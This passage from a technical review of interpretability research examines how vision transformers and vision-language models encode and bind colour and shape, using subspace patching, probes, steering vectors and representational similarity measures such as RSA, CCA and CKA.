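The pictures contained objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. The exact pixel values of each colour varied from picture to picture, so a network couldn't succeed by comparing single pixels. In the discrimination task, the network had to answer "same" if two objects matched in both colour and shape, and "different" otherwise. In a harder task, the network was given two pairs of objects and had to answer "same" if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. Lepori and colleagues took networks already trained on large image collections and trained them further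 on 6,400 pictures for each task. CLIP and DINOv2, a successor to DINO, then got at least 98 per cent of new pictures right in both tasks.

Neither task requires the network to name a colour, so the experimenters tested for colour through the same-or-different comparison. Suppose the base picture shows an orange cross and a brown cross, and the source picture contains another brown object. They copied the candidate colour part of the brown object's representation into that of the orange cross. If that part carries colour, the network should now represent two brown crosses and answer "same". They chose source pictures whose answer was "different", so that transferring the source's answer could not produce "same". They also gave one of two matching objects a new colour, which should change the answer to "different", and ran a corresponding search for shape.

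Changing the answer to "same" is the stricter test. If the patch also altered the orange cross's shape, the two objects would no longer match and the answer would stay "different". A change from "same" to "different" would not reveal this error, because any mismatch produces the predicted answer.

Lepori and colleagues ran a separate search for each property at each layer and penalised copying many coordinates. In most of the networks, each object covered four patches. During the search they shuffled the source object's four vectors, so that the copied part had to represent the colour of the whole object rather than details of one corner.

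In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, the search found separate subspaces for colour and shape, and changing one property left the other intact. From layer 5 onwards (of 12, counting from 0), these interventions did no better than chance. At around this depth in CLIP, attention shifts from image patches in the same object to those in the other object. The network has probably compared the objects by then and no longer uses the colours stored in their patches.

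The harder task gave a direct example of information that a probe can read but the network does not use. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe could tell whether the two objects in a pair matched each other. At layer 5, adding the probe's direction for "different" to the representation of a matching pair reliably changed the network's final answer. In deeper layers the probe was just as accurate, but adding its direction no longer had this effect.

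### Colours the network has never met

A network could pass these tests by memorising which of 16 colour patterns go together. To check for this, Lepori and colleagues put new vectors into the colour or shape subspace of both objects. The network should answer "same" when the two new vectors are identical and "different" when they are not.

Sums of two real colour or shape vectors worked well, and averages of two worked less well. Vectors with each coordinate drawn separately from its usual range had limited success, and random vectors failed completely. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on recognising particular colours, but it isn't a general test of whether two vectors are equal. Sums may have done better than averages, even though averages stay closer to real colours, because a sum is twice the average of the same two vectors. Two different sums therefore lie twice as far apart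 as the corresponding averages and are easier to tell apart.

The colour and shape subspaces were less distinct in four other transformers: DINO, MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures), a network trained to label ImageNet photographs, and one trained on the task from random weights. MAE still got 98 per cent right on the discrimination task, and the ImageNet network 97.5 per cent, so a network can be highly accurate without clearly separate subspaces. Separate subspaces also do not guarantee wide generalisation. On realistic computer-generated scenes, CLIP scored 93.9 per cent but DINOv2 scored only 48 per cent, about what guessing would give.

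Networks in which interventions worked better were also more accurate on combinations of colour and shape left out of training. This is a correlation, like the one Uselis and colleagues found between factored codes and accurate probes. Lepori and colleagues also tried to produce separate subspaces for shape and colour. They trained a transformer from random weights on 32 of the 256 combinations and penalised it whenever probes failed to read shape from one half of each vector at layer 3 and colour from the other half. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose from 76 to 86.1 per cent, though some of the gain may come from the extra labels that the probes supplied. A different penalty, which encouraged attention first within objects and then between them, raised accuracy to 92.3 per cent, so separating the subspaces isn't the only way to improve generalisation.

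### Could the search create what it finds?

A search that adjusts a patch until the network's answers change might produce a representation that the network never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units that outputs its input. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output with weight 2 but is always zero. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output. The hidden units' values are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5.

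With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, patching along the direction in which units 1 and 2 rise equally gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the source input. But the patch used the difference in unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally silent. Unit 3, which carries the input to the output, didn't change.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the language model GPT-2 Small, which had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Copying only the part of one layer's internal activations that lay along a learned direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, but copying all of that layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent.

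Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same removal test to unit 3 of the three-unit network, a representation everyone accepts as genuine. Copying unit 3 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the removal, so the test can reject a genuine representation. They also noted that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything.

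That reply weakens one test, but the general worry has grown. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, made a language model behave as though the gender of a sentence's subject determined whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the man" took "is" and "the woman" took "are". No competent model of English would connect the two. The search had combined a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated one that controls the verb. It used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, but a rotation alone also had some effect. The method becomes meaningless if the maps are unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under mild assumptions such maps can match any network to any algorithm, and reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights.

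The training objective also affects the result. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned patches with copying the whole activation vector at the same place, which requires no learning. In six small language models, the learned patch moved the output significantly further than the full copy did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Part of a vector can have a larger effect than the whole when the rest of the vector moves the output in the opposite direction, and a search that rewards larger effects will favour such parts. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the search to match the effect of the whole vector. Lepori and colleagues used an objective that rewards larger effects, so their scores may overstate how much the network relies on the subspaces.

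To guard against false results, they limited their search to a rotation and a choice of coordinates. They applied it to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, where Makelov and colleagues think false results are less likely. As a control, they copied the colour part from the wrong object in the source picture, and the answers changed no more often than expected by chance. This is evidence against the simplest artefact, a fixed push towards "same", which would change the answers whichever object the copied part came from. The search also failed in the deeper layers, so it can't create the structure in every layer. A subtler artefact remains possible, but it would have to depend on whether the copied colour matches the other object's.

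### Turning a red rose blue

Another way to reduce the risk is to choose the direction without looking at the network's answers. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* with Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. These vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. Each encoder turned a test picture into 256 vectors, which then entered the language model.

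Savietto and colleagues first made a concept vector for each of six colours, a direction meant to represent that colour. One method averaged vectors from pictures containing the colour, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. The other trained a probe to detect the colour and used the probe's direction. To steer a model from colour A to colour B, they changed every one of the picture's vectors by the same formula:

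h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

Here h is the original vector, v_A and v_B are the two concept vectors, and h · v_A measures how far h extends in the direction of A. If A is red, B is blue and h extends 6 units in the red direction, the formula removes those 6 units and adds 6 in the blue direction. The vector for a patch with no red barely changes, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose the strength of the edit.

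The concept vectors came only from synthetic pictures of plain shapes, with one shade for each colour. In the test, the model had to name the colour of the main object in each of 60 photographs, ten for each colour. Steering counted as a success only if the model named the colour it was steered towards. In one demonstration, Qwen called a red rose blue, while the rest of its description stayed fluent and relevant.

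The researchers also made vectors for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, and tested them on synthetic pictures with several objects. Steering from a red square to a blue triangle counted as a success only if the model reported the triangle, stopped reporting the square, and still reported a third object. In a smaller experiment, they steered shapes in photographs.

| Test | Source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
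|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, photographs | Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| | Constrained probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| | Class average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour-shape pairs, synthetic pictures | Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| | Constrained probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| | Class average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Shapes, photographs | Probe | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| | Constrained probe | 9.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
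| | Class average | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

The colour probes detected colours in new synthetic pictures with at least 99.6 per cent accuracy, but their directions almost never steered Qwen or Gemma. Savietto and colleagues think the probes learned shortcuts. A probe is trained only to separate the classes, and the best direction for that may differ from the direction in which the colour changes the activations. Suppose unit 1 responds to redness plus glare, and unit 2 to glare alone. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the glare. But making an object redder raises only unit 1, so a step along the probe's direction would also lower unit 2, which redness doesn't affect. If glare is equally common in red and other pictures, subtracting one class's average activations from the other's cancels the glare, and the difference points along unit 1.

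A simpler probe, which averaged all the patches before classifying them, supports this explanation. It was only 88 per cent accurate at detecting colour-shape pairs in Qwen, but its directions steered the model in 53.5 per cent of cases, whereas the directions from a probe that was 99.9 per cent accurate never did.

The constrained probes kept only the ten main directions of variation that a code built from separate colours and shapes would need for the 36 pairs. This usually helped, and in InternVL these probes beat class averages in all three tests. The best way to find a usable direction therefore depends on the model. A failed attempt is also ambiguous, because the formula makes only a small change when the activations hardly extend along the chosen direction.

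Shapes in photographs were much harder to steer. Savietto and colleagues suggest that colour looks much the same on a synthetic square and a real object, whereas "square" can mean a plain geometric figure or the rough outline of a swimming pool. Success also depended heavily on the starting shape. With class averages, steering Qwen away from a star worked 86 per cent of the time, but steering it away from a square worked only 1 per cent of the time. The evidence for a reusable representation is therefore much stronger for colour than for shape.

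### How the concept vectors are arranged

If colour and shape contribute separate parts, the vectors for a red square and a red circle should be more alike than those for a red square and a blue circle. Savietto and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In all three models, pairs that shared a colour or shape were clearly more similar than pairs that shared neither, and which colour or shape they shared made little difference. This fits a factored code, but the constrained probes favour such a pattern by design, and class averages hide differences between individual pictures.

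The researchers then made vectors for 100 hues spaced evenly around a standard colour wheel. The vectors formed an uneven closed loop, with the greens bunched together. Similarity between vectors fell steadily over about a quarter of the wheel, reached a minimum and then rose again for some more distant hues. Savietto and colleagues attribute the bunching to colour words, but leave open whether the language model causes it. The wheel may be partly responsible, since equal steps around it do not look equal and a wide stretch of it looks green.

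The three models arranged the hues in nearly the same way. The RSA correlations were 0.93 between Qwen and InternVL, 0.94 between Qwen and Gemma, and 0.98 between InternVL and Gemma. Such agreement doesn't prove that the models share features, as the networks that relied on a single pixel showed. The comparison also used only plain coloured squares.

The models also made more errors when concept vectors overlapped more. In a search task, they had to detect whether a target, such as a purple heart, was present among 2 to 40 other shapes. The researchers grouped the pictures by how similar the target's vector was to that of the most similar other object. As this similarity rose, the models missed more targets that were present and reported more that were absent. Its correlation with accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.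 These correlations are between group averages, so they are weak evidence of how well overlap predicts a single answer. Similarity also depends largely on whether objects share a colour or a shape, which could make the search harder for other reasons.

A second task separates these explanations somewhat better. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a target colour. The more clearly one square's concept vector stood out as similar to the target's, the more confident the model was, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84. Confidence correlated less strongly with distance around the colour wheel, at 0.60 to 0.66. Both measures predicted the model's choice about equally well, around 70 per cent of the time. Nobody changed the overlap to see whether the errors changed with it, so the overlap may result from whatever causes the errors rather than cause them itself.

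### What does a changed answer establish?

If replacing the colour vector in a network's activations changes its answer about colour as predicted, the later layers can respond to that change. An accurate probe cannot establish this. If the same replacement vector works for a rose, a car and a shirt, that is also evidence that the network represents colour consistently, because a network with unrelated codes for red on each object would not respond to the same vector in all three cases.

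A direction can control a network's answer even if the network doesn't normally rely on it. In *Parasite Features*, a search on the language model Llama 3.1 found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to hold the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Patching it changed the tens digit as predicted, but removing it altogether lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed it. Removal can also mislead, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for what is missing. Lovering and Pavlick's causal test failed in a similar way, when their classifier still distinguished layouts after they erased the layout direction.

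A patch can also put the network into a state that no real picture would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural activations lie within a circle, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point outside the circle, about 1.4 times as far from the centre. They found that several common methods, including patches based on class averages, produce such unnatural states. These are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also activate normally inactive pathways and give the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

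The photograph experiment leaves another gap because it tested only the model's answers about colour. In the test with pairs, one object's colour and shape changed together, while the other object had to stay the same. A stricter experiment would steer only an object's colour, then test the model's answers about both its colour and its shape. It would also remove the colour direction and check that the model can no longer name the colour but can still name the shape.

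## How does a network keep track of which colour belongs to which shape?

If a picture contains one object, a network that detects red and detects a circle has found a red circle. With two objects, detecting the features isn't enough, because a red circle and a green square have the same colours and shapes as a green circle and a red square. The network must also work out which features belong together, which psychologists and neuroscientists call the binding problem.

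Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up the vectors for its objects. The table shows these sums for the two-unit factored code introduced at the start, in which the red circle is (5, 3), and for the conjunctive code, which has one unit for each combination of colour and shape.

| Scene | Factored code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and green square | (5, 3) + (1, 3) = (6, 6) | (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1) |
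| Green circle and red square | (3, 1) + (3, 5) = (6, 6) | (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The two factored totals are identical because both are the sum of the same four parts, one each for red, green, circle and square. No probe could therefore tell the scenes apart, however flexible it was, and extra units would not help. The part for red is the same for every shape, so it can be reused with any of them, but it doesn't record which shape was red.

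The conjunctive code distinguishes the scenes, but its units can't be reused across different combinations of colour and shape. It also needs 64 units for eight colours and eight shapes, while a factored code needs no more than 16.

One compromise is for a network to have a part for each colour, a part for each shape and a further part for each combination, and to add these together. The encoders that Uselis and colleagues tested were only partly factored, so they may do something like this. A network can also avoid adding the objects together. Vision transformers, in which Lepori and colleagues found separate colour and shape subspaces, keep a separate vector for each patch of the picture. But an object may cover many patches, and many transformers also have a summary token, an extra vector that collects information from the whole picture.

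When binding fails, features of different objects can combine into an object that isn't there, which psychologists call an illusory conjunction. People are prone to this when they have to judge a crowded picture quickly. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models for this error, predicting it would occur where objects share features. For example, a triplet of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle may lead a model to report a yellow X. The models tested described scenes less accurately when the scenes contained more of these triplets.

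### How much of the pairing survives in one vector?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, proposed a way to measure binding in bits. They describe each scene with two lists. The feature list records whether each colour and each shape is present, and the object list, O, records whether each combination is present. The binding information in a vector Z is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about the object list:

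binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about O before the vector Z is known, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two scenes in the table are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit. The conjunctive total reduces the uncertainty to 0 bits, but the factored total leaves it at 1 bit and so contains no binding information.

Knowing the features rules out some objects, since a scene without red has no red circle. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter measure, which subtracts the information the vector holds about the feature list. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, they trained probes to predict which objects were present and added up the probes' losses, measured in bits. Imperfect probes inflate this estimate, so the first measure is a minimum.

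Each of their pictures contained 18 different objects, which together used six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. The network was DINOv2-Large. In the test pictures, the object list had 39.9 bits of uncertainty, and the table gives the share of that uncertainty that each probe removed.

| Where the probe looked | Kind of probe | Binding information | Binding information beyond features |
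|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention with quadratic readout | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe multiplies pairs of activations before weighting and adding them, so it can respond to two features occurring together. It recovered almost as much information about the combinations from the summary token as a deep network with about 46 times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues then made the quadratic probe use one set of weights for red in every red object and another for circle in every circle. The remaining uncertainty rose only from 22.0 to 24.4 bits. So the summary token's record of combinations also seems to use reusable parts, but a probe has to multiply those parts to read the combinations.

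The linear result appears to contradict that of Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They also read a single vector for the whole picture, but their linear probe named the colour of a given object, such as the cube, with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, even for combinations missing from the probe's training. Their scenes had two objects rather than 18, and that difference probably matters more than the choice of network. CLIP and DINOv2 had fairly similar scores when Huang and colleagues tested both on the same crowded pictures, and CLIP's score fell as they added colours and shapes.

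With two objects, a probe that could detect only which colours were present would be right about half the time, so the usual chance level of one in eight is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a version of CLIP to recognise colours without linking them to objects, and a probe on its picture vectors scored 66 per cent. A probe on ordinary CLIP's picture vectors scores well above that. It could not do so if those vectors were strictly sums of reusable parts, so they must preserve something about which colour belongs to which object.

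CLIP could not reliably tell a correct caption from one with the colours swapped; Koishigarina and colleagues measured accuracies of 50 to 56 per cent. Using probes, however, they recovered which colour belonged to which shape from the caption vectors. Earlier researchers had taken the same failure to mean that CLIP ignored this pairing, but the probe results show that the fault lies in how CLIP compares a picture with a caption. Applying a linear map to the caption vectors improved the matching.

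### Which patches belong to the same object?

Keeping a separate vector for each patch helps only if the network can tell which patches form one object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide from two patches' vectors whether the patches came from the same object. They used ordinary photographs of scenes with labelled objects.

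A linear probe cannot tell whether two patches belong to the same car, because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores. Suppose patches of one car score 3 and patches of another score 1. Two patches from the same car then total 6 or 2, while a mixed pair totals 4. Because 4 lies between 2 and 6, no single threshold separates mixed pairs from matching ones. A quadratic probe can multiply values from the two patches instead. If one component of a patch's vector is +1 for the first car and −1 for the second, the product is +1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mixed one. The actual probe projects each patch's vector onto a small number of directions, multiplies the two patches' values along each direction, and adds the products, some with their signs reversed.

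Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The quadratic probe did better than this in every network, though only slightly in MAE:

| Network | Best accuracy in any layer | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 points |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 points |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
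| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 points |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| MAE | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

These models are all vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the signal, and the training task must matter. A model with a weak signal can still do well, as MAE did on Lepori and colleagues' same-or-different task.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the signal. In one layer of DINOv2, they took the part of each patch's vector that the probe used and shuffled it among the patches of the picture. When new readouts were trained to outline individual objects, their overlap with the true outlines was 28.2 per cent, down from 35.1 per cent without the shuffling. The network also did worse on its original training task. As with other interventions, some of the damage may come from unnatural activations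 rather than from the loss of binding.

In a picture with two identical red cars, the probe separated the cars best in the middle layers of DINOv2. Towards the end of the network, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. This is compatible with the 92.2 per cent of binding information that Huang and colleagues found in the final layer's patches, because the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues never put the same combination in a picture twice. Their probe had to detect whether a red circle was present, which doesn't require telling one red circle from another. The final layer could therefore still encode that the cars are red after losing information about which car is which.

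### Finding one small object in a crowd

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) compares the patches with the summary vector in a harder task. Each picture contained one small target, a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these had the target's colour and some had its shape, but none had both. The paper uses a probe on the encoder SigLIP to predict the target's colour and shape.

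The researchers also made a second version of each picture by swapping the target's colour or shape with that of another object. The swap changed the right answer but left the number of objects of each colour and shape the same, so a network that only added up features could not have told the two versions apart. A probe scored only if it got both versions right, which guessing would achieve 2.8 per cent of the time.

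Probes scored 3.2 per cent on the summary vector and 3.5 per cent on the average of all 729 patches. A "foveated" probe scored 93.5 per cent without being given the target's location. It learned a single vector for scoring patches by relevance, then averaged the patches, weighting the most relevant most heavily. A probe that was given the target's location and averaged only the target's patches scored 99.3 per cent.

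The average of all 729 patches fails partly because it dilutes the target's signal. If changing the target affects four patches, the average moves by only about half a per cent as much as those four do, and every other object in the scene also affects it. The probes seem to have relied on feature counts instead. Increasing the number of distractors with the target's shape from one to three raised the accuracy of the probe that used the average by 28.4 points, while the same increase in distractors with the other possible shape lowered it by 24.9 points.

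Binding failure explains only part of this. In another version every object was black, and the probe had only to find the one circle or triangle. The average still scored about 35 points below the foveated probe, which suggests that small objects in a crowded image are hard to pick out from the average even when there is no colour to assign. The comparison is inexact because the target was also half as large as before. Crowding and tiny targets may also explain why the summary vector did so much worse here than in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

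Each test on photographs paired two questions about objects of the same kind but different colours, such as an upper and a lower animal. The foveated probe, whose patches were selected based on the question, got both right 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for the single vectors. Even with the correct region supplied, the score was only 33 per cent. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute this largely to noisy labels and objects with several colours.

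### Do shared parts cause wrong answers?

A probe can find the pairing in the patches even if the model doesn't use it to answer. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of wrong answers in vision-language models. They started from a psychological theory that reusable codes help people generalise but interfere with one another when people process several objects at once, so people attend to objects one at a time.

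In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL was first shown single letters in four colours. The similarities between its patch vectors had a correlation of 0.93 with an ideal factored pattern, in which objects that share a colour or shape are partly similar, and 0.63 with an ideal conjunctive pattern, in which each combination of colour and shape is similar only to itself. The second correlation is that high because every object resembles itself in both patterns. When the model then had to search for a target such as a green T, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape.

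Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that interference between overlapping codes causes the errors. This fits Savietto and colleagues' finding that errors increase with the overlap between concept vectors, but the evidence is indirect. Wick (2026) explains in *Do vision-language models search like humans?* that looking at green things is a sensible way to find a green T, and that people do it too.

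They tested pointing as a remedy, training one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to list the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in a picture before answering, and another copy to answer directly. Both were nearly perfect at finding a single target among 49 distractors. When there were more targets, which should have made the task easier, only the pointing model still did well. In a counting task, the models trained on pictures of up to ten objects. On pictures with more objects, the direct model's accuracy fell to zero, while the pointing model still counted well.

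Pointing also seems to involve a search inside the model. In Molmo, a model already trained to point, attention focused on one object at a time. When the experimenters replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for another, the model became more likely to give the second object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in one layer. This is good evidence that attention controls where the model points. It is weaker evidence that attending to one object at a time explains the whole improvement, because the pointing model also learned from the colour and shape of each object it listed.

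### Do current models still mix objects up?

Wick gave several commercial models a similar search, for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were right 50 and 54 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were among the best models in mid-2026, were both right 98 per cent of the time. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning for each extra letter. When colour alone identified the target, extra letters did not lengthen its reasoning. People similarly take longer to find a combination of colour and shape as the display grows, but not to find a single distinctive colour. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in all, so a model can solve this search without writing out each step.

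A model can sometimes answer a question about colour correctly without binding the colour to its object. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) asked small open models for the colour of an object in a scene. One of the two wrong options was the colour of another object in the scene. Idefics2 got 77.1 per cent right with the picture and 54.3 per cent with a plain grey image instead, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Some of its success must therefore have come from the usual colours of such objects or from some other clue in the wording.

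The newest models still make mistakes on picture questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, about half of them involving pictures. One question asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which requires linking colours to particular letters. To pass a group of four similar questions, a model had to answer each correctly four times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2 per cent of the visual groups, Gemini 4 Neon passed 77.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62.4 per cent.

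Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, but the largest groups were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues did not count illusory conjunctions separately, so we can't tell from the results how common they still are. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but its visual score only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Pointing may work better than general reasoning because it ties each step to a place in the picture.

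## How can two networks be compared when their neurons do not correspond?

To compare two networks whose units do not correspond, researchers usually show both the same pictures. They measure the distances between each network's responses to different pictures, then compare these distances across the two networks. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes how neuroscientists use such patterns of distances to characterise what a population of neurons encodes. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) points out that the method avoids matching units only because both systems receive the same stimuli.

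Suppose that three networks place red, orange and blue at these distances:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Red and blue | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Orange and blue | 3 | 6 | 1 |

A single unit could produce the distances in any of these columns. Its activations for red, orange and blue might be 0, 1 and 4 in network A, 0, 2 and 8 in B, and 0, 3 and 4 in C. Network B has the same arrangement as A at twice the size, so their distances have a correlation of 1. Network C puts orange closer to blue, while A puts it closer to red. To correlate A with C, we subtract the average distance, 2.67, from each distance in their columns, which leaves (−1.67, 1.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 1.33, −1.67). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 0.67. Dividing by 4.67, the sum of squares of either list, gives a correlation of about 0.14. The two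 arrangements have little in common except that red and blue are the farthest apart in both.

### Networks that named colours

Laakso and Cottrell used this method in 1998 to answer Fodor and Lepore, and published a longer version in 2000. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample were readings of how much light it reflected at different wavelengths. To imitate species with different sense organs, they presented the samples in four ways:

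| Encoding | What the network received | Correlation with the "real" encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | – |
| Binary | The same readings written as 96 binary digits | About 0.6 |
| Gaussian | Each reading as a bump of activity over five units | Nearly 1 |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's number in the list | Close to 0 |

The last encoding is only partly arbitrary. The list was sorted by colour, so a sample's number carried some information about its category.

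Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights. Each network had one hidden layer of three units. They measured the distance between the hidden-layer vectors for every pair of samples and correlated these distances between networks. The correlations were always above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding. They were above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower between these and the sequential encoding.

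Much of the agreement between "species" was therefore already present in the inputs. The real and Gaussian encodings had almost the same pattern of distances before any training, and unsurprisingly the networks did too. The binary encoding is better evidence, because the correlation rose from about 0.6 in the inputs to more than 0.8 in the hidden layers.

A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, using the sequential encoding and a fuller version of the real encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. Their correlation with the inputs was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the inputs. But networks with different encodings now correlated at only about 0.3. Laakso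 and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. The inputs had least in common in this comparison, so the evidence for agreement across very different senses is weak.

The experiments show that networks can be compared without deciding what their dimensions mean, but they don't resolve Fodor and Lepore's later objection that representations can have similar distances between them without having similar content. The training also guaranteed some agreement, because every network had to produce the same five labels. A network that gathers each category into a tight cluster places reds close together and far from greens, which alone raises its correlation with any other such network. Laakso and Cottrell intended this, since they were asking how similar networks become when they already use the same categories.

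### What each measure ignores

Researchers have since devised many ways to score the match between two networks, which differ mainly in what they ignore. In the formulas below, X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. The experimenter first subtracts each column's average from its entries. ‖X‖ is the overall size of X, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

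Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, generalises the calculation for the three colours:

RSA = correlation (distances between stimuli in X, distances between stimuli in Y)

When RSA uses ordinary straight-line distances, rotating or reflecting activation space does not affect the score, because every distance stays the same. Correlating the two networks' distances also removes differences in overall scale. The experimenter chooses both the distance and the correlation, however, so RSA is a family of measures. Many studies define the distance between two stimuli as 1 minus the correlation between their activations, which removes differences in how strongly each stimulus activates the layer overall. Some rotations change this distance, because the correlation subtracts each stimulus's mean activation across units, and this treats one direction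 in activation space differently from the others. A rank correlation between the two networks' distances uses only their order. For networks A and C, it would raise the score from 0.14 to 0.5.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for matching directions. It picks one direction in each network so that the stimuli's positions along the two are as highly correlated as possible. It then picks another pair, uncorrelated with the pair already chosen, and continues until it has used up the smaller layer. One common score averages the squares of these correlations, ρ₁ to ρₚ, where p is the number of units in the smaller layer:

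CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p

CCA may stretch any direction by any amount, so it ignores every invertible linear map, which means any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that loses no information. There is a good reason to ignore these maps, because if we stretch a layer's activations and shrink the next layer's weights to match, the network's output stays the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept this argument but think that CCA ignores too much. Suppose the three colours form a triangle in each of two networks with two units. A linear map can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA gives a perfect score whether orange lies next to red or next to blue. They proved that the problem is general. Once the layers have at least as many units as there are stimuli, and the stimuli's vectors are linearly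 independent, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the activations are. Some layers of image networks do have more units than their training set has pictures.

They also argue that it matters how much the activations vary along each direction. Gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the activations vary a lot, and networks trained from different random weights tend to share these directions. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, therefore first discards the directions in which the activations vary least. Another variant, PWCCA, gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the activations.

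Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For each network, it makes a table of inner products between stimuli, each found by multiplying two stimuli's centred activations unit by unit and adding the products. It then measures the angle between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

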